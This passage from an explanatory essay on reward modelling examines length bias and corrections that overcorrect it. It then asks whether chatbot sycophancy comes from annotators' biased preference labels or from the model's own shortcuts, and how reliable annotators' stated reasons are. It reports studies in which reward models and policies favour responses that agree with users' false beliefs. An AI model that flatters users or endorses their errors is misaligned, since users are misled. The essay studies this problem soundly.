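| Correct, minus a fixed length penalty | 0.69 | −0.69 | 65 | 0.65 |

The correct model matches no more labels than the word counter, because it can only guess when a response just repeats itself. Developers therefore could not tell from accuracy alone which of the two they had. The two models do differ in loss, and a policy trained on the scores would also reveal the difference, because the word counter adds 0.62 to the score for every repetition.

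The last row shows how correcting for length can go wrong. The correct model scores the longer response 0.69 higher on average, so its scores still correlate with length. A developer who regards any such correlation as bias could remove it by subtracting 0.69 from the longer response's score in every pair. The adjusted model would then predict that needed content wins two thirds of the time, when it actually wins four fifths. It would also predict that repetition wins only a third of the time, although the annotators did not mind it. The adjusted model's loss is about as high as the word counter's.

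"Blind to length" can therefore mean that a model's scores are uncorrelated with length across responses, or that the score of a given response stays the same when someone adds or removes padding. The correct model meets only the second definition. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) draws a similar distinction for language data generally, between features that carry no information about the label on their own and features that have no causal effect on it.

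A fixed penalty could not repair the word counter either, because it would have to turn a gap of 0.62 into 1.39 in one half of the data and into 0 in the other. The model needs information about which half a pair belongs to, and preference labels do not include it.

The labels also do not show whether annotators prefer longer responses for their length alone. In the example, if repetition neither helps nor harms the user, the even split on the repetition pairs shows that they do not. Real datasets do not separate out such pairs. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that preference labels cannot distinguish a feature that really makes responses better from one that every annotator is equally biased towards. If the true reward of all long responses is raised by some amount and the annotators' assumed bias towards them is lowered by the same amount, every predicted choice stays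 the same.

### How much of the preference for length is excess

*A Long Way to Go* shows how hard it is to isolate the valid part of length, though its figures are dated because they come from 7-billion-parameter Llama models from 2023. The paper sorted responses from before and after reinforcement learning into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared average rewards within each bin, where length could explain almost none of the gain. The improvement within bins made up only 2% of the total gain in reward on questions answered with the help of web pages, 27% on synthetic dialogues, and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

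They also replaced the learned reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On the web questions, simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to the original one in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a policy trained with the learned reward model. On the other two datasets, the policy trained with the formula scored one percentage point higher than the one trained with the reward model.

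Some of the 98% of the gain on web questions attributed to length may be real improvement, because binning responses by length also counts the effects of whatever comes with length, including extra content. Training on the length formula seems to have improved content too. The policy trained on it wrote responses averaging 118 tokens and did better than picking the longest of eight samples from the original model, which gave responses averaging 141 tokens that the simulated annotators preferred only 48% of the time. The researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting from the reference model discouraged repetition, so the policy gained length through more descriptive writing. They also warn that the simulated annotators, which were language models, may have a length bias of their own.

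Their comparison of labels with scores gives better evidence that the reward model relied too much on length. Choosing the longer response matched only 55.7% of the human labels on the web questions, yet the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length across sets of eight responses to the same prompt. The researchers then added training pairs in which a response to the given prompt was preferred over a response to a different prompt. This cut the correlation to 0.35, while accuracy rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%. About half of the correlation was therefore unnecessary for predicting the labels.

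Removing the remaining correlation with length reduced accuracy more. When the researchers balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each length difference, the correlation on web questions fell to −0.13 and accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. But lower accuracy did not always lead to a worse policy. On the Stack Exchange questions, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, yet simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy's responses to the standard policy's 57% of the time, and those responses were much shorter.

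Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two parts of length directly. They model a response's quality as the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response. They estimate it with conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is given the prompt.

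In one test, GPT-4 compared altered versions of its own answers with the originals. Answers pasted three times over, which were longer but contained no new information, won less than half of their comparisons. Detailed answers beat the originals, which in turn beat concise ones. Answers full of broad, unrelated details lost heavily, although they contained about as much information as the originals. Information therefore has to be relevant to count in a response's favour, and relevance is hard to capture in a single measure of quantity.

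The judge in these tests was GPT-4, which may favour longer responses more than people do. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, compared its choices with human labels on a dataset of conversations. The human labels tended to favour longer responses. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer response, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. Saito and colleagues add that a preference for longer answers does not prove bias, since those answers may be better.

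### Corrections that go too far

Overcorrection happens when a method removes so much of a bias that real differences in quality disappear or the opposite bias takes over. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found overcorrection in two methods for correcting length bias, again on the web questions. One balanced the training pairs by length. The other, ODIN, trained separate scores for quality and length and then discarded the length score. An ordinary reward model matched 62.2% of the labels, compared with 59.1% for the model trained on balanced pairs and 57.9% for ODIN.

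Bu and colleagues attribute the loss to prompts for which people rightly want longer answers. They contrast open-ended requests, such as "Explain to me like I'm five", with narrow questions, such as what makes garlic spicy. On the pairs they call length-sensitive, the ordinary model chose the wrong answer 19% of the time, while the corrected models did so 44% to 45% of the time.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because a pair counted as length-sensitive whenever the annotator had chosen the longer response, whatever the prompt asked for. Any method that reduces a preference for length will make more errors on such pairs and fewer on the rest, even if it removes only bias. Errors on the remaining pairs fell from 64% to 37–39%. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence that the corrections discarded something useful, but that could include the annotators' own bias towards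 length as well as their sound judgements.

Their alternative keeps both scores and lets the prompt decide how much length should count:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is the quality score, $\ell$ is the length score and $p$ is a weight that the model predicts from the prompt alone. This formula raised accuracy to 63.2% and reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.51 to about zero. With two other base models, and on the Stack Exchange data, it did better than both older corrections but slightly worse than an ordinary reward model. The formula suits requests for detail, where the prompt shows how much the user wants. It cannot distinguish padding from content when two long responses answer the same prompt, because both get the same weight.

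More recent reward models can have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on grade-school arithmetic problems. For each problem, they prepared a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a wordier version of the correct answer, averaging 477 words. A reward model should prefer the wordier correct answer to the incorrect one as often as it prefers the shorter correct answer to the incorrect one.

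An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the concise answers but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models were instead more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this may have introduced the opposite bias. The experiment did not vary the curation, so it cannot confirm the cause.

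The test allows for some preference about length, since a person might reasonably prefer 171 words of arithmetic to 477. A reward model errs when it lets that difference outweigh correctness. To reduce this error, Fein and colleagues used the same averaging method as Vennemeyer and colleagues to find a direction for wordiness in a model's activations, then removed that direction before the model computed its score. This narrowed the gap both for models that favoured wordy answers and for those that penalised them, without lowering accuracy on the concise answers.

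Other length corrections have raised accuracy. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates how the average score changes with length and subtracts the trend, which improved RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. However, Lamparth and colleagues found that the method can hide a reversed bias. When they pooled responses to all prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones a policy chooses between, all four recent reward models they tested ended up favouring shorter responses.

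They distinguish two causes of overcorrection. A penalty may be too large, in which case a smaller one will work. Or it may target a feature that carries real information, in which case changing the penalty's size does not generally solve the problem. The fixed penalty in the 100-pair example has the second fault. Penalties can also have side effects. One that shortened a policy's responses also made the policy overconfident.

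### Pairs that change only length or only content

When length and content vary together, one way to separate their effects is to construct pairs in which only one of them changes. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite responses from 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding filler or cutting redundant sentences, while others kept the length but changed the content, such as by removing details.

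The researchers then checked how a reward model's preferences responded to rewrites that kept the meaning. They counted 47% of pairs as length-biased, meaning that more than half of a pair's rewrites reversed the model's preference. This figure does not describe preference data in general, because they had deliberately selected pairs in which the longer response won.

Suppose the model ranks a long response A above a short response B, but ranks B higher once A is cut to B's length. The method then adds a training pair of B and the shortened A, with B labelled as better. It also adds pairs in which A is labelled as better than an equally long version of itself with worse content.

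The new label for B comes from a change in the reward model's preference, and no person judged the shortened pair. If cutting A removed something the annotator had valued, the label trains the model to ignore a real advantage. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to discard rewrites that changed the meaning, and they acknowledge that their method assumes content and length can be cleanly separated. That assumption is reasonable for filler but much less so for an example or an extra explanation, which one user may find redundant and another may need.

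The method removed the preference for length. On pairs where people had chosen a much shorter response, one reward model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. A model that ignored length and could not judge content would also score about 50%, so this result alone does not show better judgement of content. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%. The effect on the policy was more encouraging, as its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19.0% to 37.2% while its responses became about half as long.

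### Classifiers have partly valid cues too

So far length looks very different from classifier shortcuts, but mostly in comparison with backgrounds and grey squares. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue that many text cues that researchers call spurious are partly valid. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name in a film review doesn't change the verdict, but removing a negation can change the meaning that a classifier has to judge. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence about the differential mounting up over time only because it contains the word "not".

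Two probabilities help distinguish irrelevant features from partly valid ones. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example would produce the label. A director's name scores low on both. Negation scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a classifier must account for "not" but cannot determine the label from that word alone. In tasks that compare two sentences, word overlap also scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency.

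Their experiments show why this matters for remedies. They planted an irrelevant cue, a pair of exclamation marks, in the data. Gradually erasing this cue from a classifier's internal representation had little effect on accuracy, but erasing word overlap lowered it sharply. Balancing the data did not stop classifiers from depending on overlap. A classifier trained only on sentence pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, although overlap had not predicted the label in its training data.

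Premise 1 therefore fails for some classifier shortcuts too, and most of the contrast in this section is between kinds of feature, not between classifiers and reward models. Padding resembles the director's name, while length that comes with needed content is closer to negation. The relevant classifier evidence for length is therefore the work on natural shortcuts in text, where explanations had mixed results, not the large recovery in the digit experiment.

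Length bias still differs from classifier shortcuts in two ways. In natural language inference, the rest of the sentence usually shows what "not" contributes, so careful readers can agree on the label. No comparable rule determines how much detail is enough. A beginner and an expert may rightly prefer different responses to the same question, and the prompt may not show which of them is asking. Annotators can also highlight the word "not", but length is a property of the whole response, and highlighting every word would only show that the response is long.

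### What a model can learn from "more thorough"

When annotators explain why they chose a longer response, they may well write "more thorough". How much a reward model can learn from the phrase depends on when they use it. If they write it for all 65 of the longer responses that won in the 100-pair example, the phrase is predictable from the label and the two lengths. It then adds no information, and a model trained to produce it could do so by counting words.

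If annotators write "more thorough" only for the 40 longer winners that added needed content, the comment separates them from the 25 that merely repeated themselves, which the labels don't do. The model can then learn that something other than length distinguishes the two groups. It is more likely that annotators also write it for some of the repetitive winners. If they do so for 15 of the 25, the comment helps only a little, because 73% of the responses with that comment added needed content, compared with 62% of all the longer winners.

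A more specific rationale helps more. "Explains how long to hold the reset button, which the other leaves out" identifies a detail that a reader can look for in both responses. Whether a response meets that criterion depends on whether it includes the detail, not on its length. "The user asked for every step" instead identifies a prompt for which detail is part of the task. A model could use such comments to learn when length should count, which is similar to the purpose of Bu and colleagues' prompt weight.

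Marked passages would allow a direct check, similar to the one Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko used on film reviews. An experimenter could delete the passage about the reset button from one copy of the response and the same number of words of repetition from another, then compare how far the score falls. If the model rewards content, the score should fall much more in the first case, but if it rewards only length, the score would fall equally in both. Experimenters who add padding to preference data can run this comparison on a large scale because they know which words add nothing.

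## Sycophancy as a bias in the preference labels

The first half of premise 2 is that annotators choose a response for what it contains. This was hard to check in the case of length but is easier in the case of sycophancy about facts. If a user insists that 18 − 12 is 5 and an annotator prefers the response that agrees, the label is wrong.

### Misreading good labels and learning bad ones

A reward model may favour agreement with the user for two reasons. The labels may be sound, but the model relies on agreement because it correlates with them, as the bird classifier relied on backgrounds. Or the annotators may favour agreement themselves, and the model accurately learns their preference.

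A simple model separates the two. Suppose that annotators choose between responses $A$ and $B$ according to

$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)} = \Delta q + b\,\Delta a .$$

Here $\Delta q$ is the difference in quality, and $\Delta a$ is 1 if only $A$ agrees with the user's false belief, −1 if only $B$ does, and 0 otherwise. The number $b$ measures label bias, a systematic error in the annotators' choices. A reward model's score difference can have the same form, with $m$ in place of $b$. The gap $m-b$ is the model's excess reliance on agreement, which it did not learn from the annotators.

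If $b=0.3$ and $m=0.5$, annotators choosing between two responses that are equally good overall pick the one that agrees with the user 57% of the time, and the reward model predicts 62%. Making the model match its labels perfectly would remove the excess of 0.2 but leave the annotators' bias of 0.3.

More data can correct the reward model's excess preference for agreement if the new pairs include some where the more agreeable response is the worse one, and if the model can detect the difference in quality. Each such pair, when labelled correctly, is a counterexample to the rule that agreement is good. But if the annotators are biased, they will mislabel many of these pairs, and the wrong labels will reinforce the rule.

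Suppose careful judges would prefer a correction to an agreeing response 60% of the time, but annotators do so only 45% of the time. With 100 labels, the observed share will typically fall within about five percentage points of 45%. With 10,000 labels, it will typically fall within half a point of 45%, which is still about 15 points below the careful judges' rate.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to annotators' working conditions. If stress or fatigue makes judgements vary randomly around a stable preference, the variation averages out over many labels. If the conditions consistently shift judgements in one direction, averaging does not remove the shift, even when annotators work independently. Checking whether annotators agree would not reveal a shift they share. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for auditing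 it, but does not measure an effect. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot responses.

### Early evidence from human preferences

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues published the first detailed evidence that preference labels are biased towards agreement with the user. They took 15,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, a set of human comparisons published by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. A logistic regression fitted to these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the annotators' choices on held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

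Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. The estimated bias towards agreement was still modest, since no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. The estimated bias depends on GPT-4's ratings, and it would be too high if agreeing responses tended to be better in some way that GPT-4 missed.

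A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 responses that agreed with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred these responses to brief corrections 95% of the time. Part of this may reflect a preference for detail, since the brief corrections gave none. The model usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time.

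Five crowd workers compared each pair of responses, one agreeing with the user's misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. They may have chosen wrongly because a persuasive falsehood fooled them, not because they wanted the response to agree with the user. Either cause produces biased labels, but better fact-checking would help only when workers are fooled.

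### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such bias makes a reward model favour agreement. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. Comparing two agreeing responses reveals nothing about whether annotators favour agreement. Only a mixed pair, with one response of each kind, can do that. Their bias statistic is the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins a mixed pair:

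$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log\frac{P_x(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P_x(y_1\succ y_0)}\right].$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing response to prompt $x$ and $y_0$ is a correcting one. Each response counts in proportion to how often the policy would generate it before preference training.

They prove that if the annotators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, the average reward for agreement is higher than the average reward for correction exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. This follows because, under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds for each pair equal $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)$, so averaging them over all mixed pairs gives the difference between the two average rewards.

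The theorem implies that corrections can earn a higher average reward than an agreeing response even if a majority of annotators prefer the agreeing response to most of the corrections. Suppose there is one agreeing response and four equally common corrections. Three of the corrections are curt, and 60% of annotators prefer the agreeing response to each of them. The fourth explains the mistake so well that only 10% prefer the agreeing response. The log-odds of preferring the agreeing response are about 0.41 for each of the first three pairs and −2.20 for the last. Their mean is about −0.25, so the corrections earn a higher reward on average.

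The mean log-odds can be negative even when agreement wins most of the votes. With nine curt corrections and one that only 1% of annotators rejected in favour of agreement, annotators would choose the agreeing response 54% of the time overall, but the mean log-odds would be about −0.09. Because a few very strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement, the share of votes for agreement cannot establish which way the average reward leans.

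Real preferences may not fit Bradley-Terry exactly. For that case, Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\text{average reward for agreement} - \text{average reward for correction}\ \ \ge\ \ B(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting the mixed-pair probabilities, and every actual and predicted probability lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an average error of two percentage points and $\delta=0.1$, the last term is about 0.22. A bias statistic of 0.3 would then guarantee that the reward favours agreement, but a statistic of 0.1 would not.

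The bias depends on what each user believes. Labels can favor agreement with users on both sides of a political argument, so a dataset with equal numbers of liberal and conservative users could still train a reward model to score agreement higher.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might have this bias. Annotators may favour a response that seems supportive even when they do not share the user's belief, or they may hold the same misconception as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses.

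### How often reward models favour agreement

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested a wrong answer.

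These figures measure bias in finished reward models. They do not show how much of it came from annotators, because nobody collected human choices between the same responses. A reward model that cannot identify the correct answer to a trivia question might give a higher score to the response that agrees with the user, even if all its training labels were sound.

Results from Fein and colleagues suggest that the model itself contributes. They measured how often a reward model that had favoured the right answer to a question switched when the user suggested a wrong one. The rate ranged from 11.7% to 86.9%, depending on the model and the set of questions. Two of the models came from the same series, Skywork, and were built on different sizes of the language model Qwen. On arithmetic problems, the model with 0.6 billion parameters switched 59.6% of the time and the one with 8 billion switched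 25.2% of the time. The smaller model also switched more often on the other three sets of questions. If both models learned from the same preference pairs, as models in one series often do, the annotators cannot account for the difference.

Preference labels from a language model can also be biased. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores responses by adding up weighted ratings of named behaviours. Gemma, an open Google model, produced the preference labels using Anthropic's written principles for Claude as a guide. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Because sycophancy had its own weight, which it does not have in an ordinary reward model, the researchers could fit a second version in which undesirable behaviours could not have positive weights.

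### When the user is right

A preference for agreement is not a bias if the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons with this in mind. In hh-rlhf, crowd workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, real users voted on pairs of responses on a public website. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four responses, in a project designed to study differences in values.

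A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each user's claim was valid and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of the 299 examples checked. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Users' claims | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
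|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Many pairs were ties. Among the rest, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that annotators generally prefer flattery.

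Chatbot Arena is the clear exception, because its voters favoured the more agreeable response most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid, which looks like label bias. This fits the conjecture that people who label responses to their own prompts are more biased, but only weakly supports it, because the datasets also differ in prompts, responses and instructions. The margins also do not control for other differences between two responses, so the more agreeable one may have been better written.

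A reward model can learn sycophancy even from correct labels. Suppose that every pair in a dataset contains one response that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, that the user is right in 80% of pairs, and that annotators always choose the correct response. A reward model that could not check the claims would minimise its loss by scoring agreement higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. It would therefore score the wrong response higher whenever the user was mistaken.

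This is an ordinary shortcut and, like length, a partly valid sign of quality. Annotators' reasons could help here, because an annotator who made a sound choice can cite what justifies it, such as the fact that makes the user's claim true. In the Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims, voters would be explaining choices that may have been wrong.

### Where a policy's sycophancy comes from

If annotators' bias were the main cause of sycophancy in chatbots, the behaviour should increase sharply when developers train models on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small open models whose developers released a version from each major stage of training. It used three benchmarks, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer after a rebuttal, how often it sides with a user's opinions, and how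 readily it validates users who ask for personal advice.

Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. After this stage, each model's score on every benchmark was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the other five, sycophancy fell or stayed the same. OLMo 3's largest increase in siding with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

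For these three models, preference training was evidently not the main source of sycophancy. This result is weaker evidence about human annotators, because little of the preference data came from human choices. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that GPT-4o rated the responses for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. *Olmo 3* (2025) combined pairs judged by a GPT model with pairs produced by delta learning, a heuristic that labels the stronger model's response as the better one.

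Human bias could also have entered earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, because frontier models that had already undergone preference training wrote much of the data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this influence.

They measured how strongly the training data activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy. In all three models' preference data, the preferred responses scored slightly higher on average than the rejected ones. To check human choices, they also scored pairs of replies to Reddit posts, and the reply that Reddit users preferred scored higher in 52–53% of pairs. Both results suggest a weak preference for sycophancy.

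Preference training can also make a policy more sycophantic even when the labels do not favour agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces sycophancy in OLMo 3 to preference pairs unrelated to agreeing with users. This may help explain why OLMo 3 accounts for three of the four increases that Yang and colleagues found.

Studies also disagree because they measure different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Claims in the prompt already swayed every model after pretraining, the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict text. A professor's claim moved these models more than a claim from a stranger described as usually wrong.

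By contrast, models that had only been pretrained largely kept their answers when the user objected with just "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every later version gave up its answers more often. Even this behaviour need not come from preference labels, since Tülu 3 gave up its answers most often after supervised fine-tuning and less often after preference training. Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models often abandoned correct answers, but the rebuttals in that study included invented arguments and citations, which put more pressure on a model than a bare objection.

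These studies concern sycophancy in the policy, which is separate from bias in the reward model. SmolLM3 sided with users' opinions about 92% of the time before preference training, so a reward model that favoured agreement could have raised that rate only slightly. Sharma and colleagues saw sycophancy in their own experiments before reinforcement learning began, and argued that a reward model that strongly discouraged it should have trained it out. How far optimisation amplifies a reward model's bias is a further question.

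The reward model may also be biased before it is trained on any labels, because developers usually build it from a pretrained language model that may already defer to claims in the prompt. Its preference for agreement could then come partly from pretraining, partly from learning the wrong pattern from correct labels, and partly from annotators who favour agreement. Explanation supervision is most likely to help with the first two.

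### Biased labels in toxicity classifiers

One objection is that classifier labels can be biased too, so label bias does not set reward models apart. Toxicity detection is a well-documented case. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that toxicity labels in widely used datasets correlated with markers of African American English. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets in that dialect offensive. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to label it offensive, so some of the original labels had depended on how people wrote as well as what they meant.

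The bias also varies with annotators' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Hiring more annotators with the same beliefs would reproduce the same errors.

The objection is correct that premise 2 can fail for classifiers. But explanation supervision had its clearest successes on tasks with reliable labels, such as the digits and the film reviews, so those experiments give little reason to expect explanations to correct biased labels.

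Other methods have reduced dialect bias without asking annotators for reasons. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxicity while suppressing the features that reveal dialect. It wrongly flagged far fewer texts in African American English, and its performance at detecting hate speech hardly changed. This approach requires a way to identify dialect. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), for example, estimated dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets.

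Sycophancy is harder to correct in this way. A classifier can safely ignore a tweet's dialect because it has no bearing on whether the tweet is toxic, but a general penalty on agreement would also penalise agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose penalising agreement only on prompts where the user's belief is false, so someone has to identify those prompts first.

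## Whether annotators can explain a bias they share

The second half of premise 2 is that annotators' explanations rest on the evidence that should decide the choice. Suppose a user states a false belief, and an annotator picks the response that agrees with it, partly because it agrees. The annotator will probably write that the response was clearer, more helpful or more accurate, not that it agreed with the user. They may not know what swayed them and so look for a reason that makes sense of the choice, or they may know and not want to admit it.

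Training on a rationale that calls the agreeing response "more accurate" could be worse than training on the label alone. The reward model learns from the label that people like the agreeing response, but with the rationale it can also learn to treat a false statement as accurate when the user believes it.

### Reports about the causes of a choice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

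Another of their experiments is closer to sycophancy. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was warm in one version and cold and intolerant in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm version rated these qualities as attractive, while most who saw the cold version rated them as irritating. The students denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed the reverse, that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less. Similarly, an annotator could like a response because it supports the user, and then sincerely judge it clearer.

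Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause them, not by observing their own thinking. Their explanations are therefore accurate when the real cause was both noticeable and plausible. If so, annotators should explain some preferences better than others. They may correctly report choosing a long response because it had more detail, since that is a plausible reason. Few people would expect to choose a response because it agreed with a false belief, so annotators may not report that reason even when it is the real one.

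Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their experiments have limits. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and some may have been right that another factor mattered more. The experimenters also did not coach people to observe their own thinking, so accurate reports may still be possible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study misidentify what introspection is supposed to observe. Even so, a model could not have learned from the shoppers' comments that position mattered.

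### Reasons for choices people did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Their explanations for the swapped faces were as detailed and confident as those for their real choices, and some cited features that only the swapped face had. Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness.

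*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the experiment to preference annotation. Each of 50 crowd workers compared 20 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf. Four times per worker, the page that asked for a justification presented the response they had rejected as their choice. The workers pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps. In another 21%, their reasons came from the swapped response. In 34.5%, the reasons still fitted their original choice, and in 35.5% they were too vague to trace to either response, such as "Good response. I like it".

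This does not show that annotators invent their reasons when nobody has swapped anything. Some workers gave reasons that still fitted their original choice, which suggests they remembered why they had made it. But developers could not use length or timing to filter out the justifications for undetected swaps, because they matched the others on both. Swaps may have been easy to miss because the page showed only one response. Many workers may also have had no strong preference, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

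People may also notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment in which 41 people chose between colour photographs. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time, but could identify 84% afterwards. Their pupils also widened more after swaps, including swaps they did not mention. Ten participants never objected during the experiment, but all ten later said they had noticed, and eight said they had simply given reasons for the picture on the screen. The evidence was weaker for black-and-white faces, where participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported.

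Annotators may not know the real reason for their preference, or they may be unwilling to state it. The difference matters little for a reward model, because the written reason is wrong in both cases. However, annotators who know what swayed them might say so if the form offered "I preferred its tone" as an acceptable answer, while a better form would not help those who do not know.

Comparing annotators' reasons would not expose the problem either, because people who share a bias may also agree on what counts as a good reason.

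### One false belief and four annotators

In an invented example, a user in Canada wants help explaining to a child that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun then. In response A, the chatbot calls this a lovely thing to teach and suggests comparing it to moving closer to a campfire. In response B, it explains that Canada has summer when its half of the Earth tilts towards the Sun. It adds that distance is not the cause, because the Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July.

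| Annotator | Choice | Rationale | What a reward model could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the user's belief | A | "Accurate and easy for a child to follow" | The claim about distance is accurate |
| Knows better but likes the warmer reply | A | "Clearer and more engaging" | Clarity outweighs a factual error |
| Must cite evidence that others can check | B | "The Earth is farthest from the Sun in July" | Responses should fit this fact |
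| Independent astronomer | B | "If distance were the cause, Australia would have summer in July too" | An explanation of the seasons must account for both hemispheres |

The annotator who shares the belief gives their real reason when they say they chose A because they thought it was accurate. Their mistake is factual, so a fact-checker could catch it.

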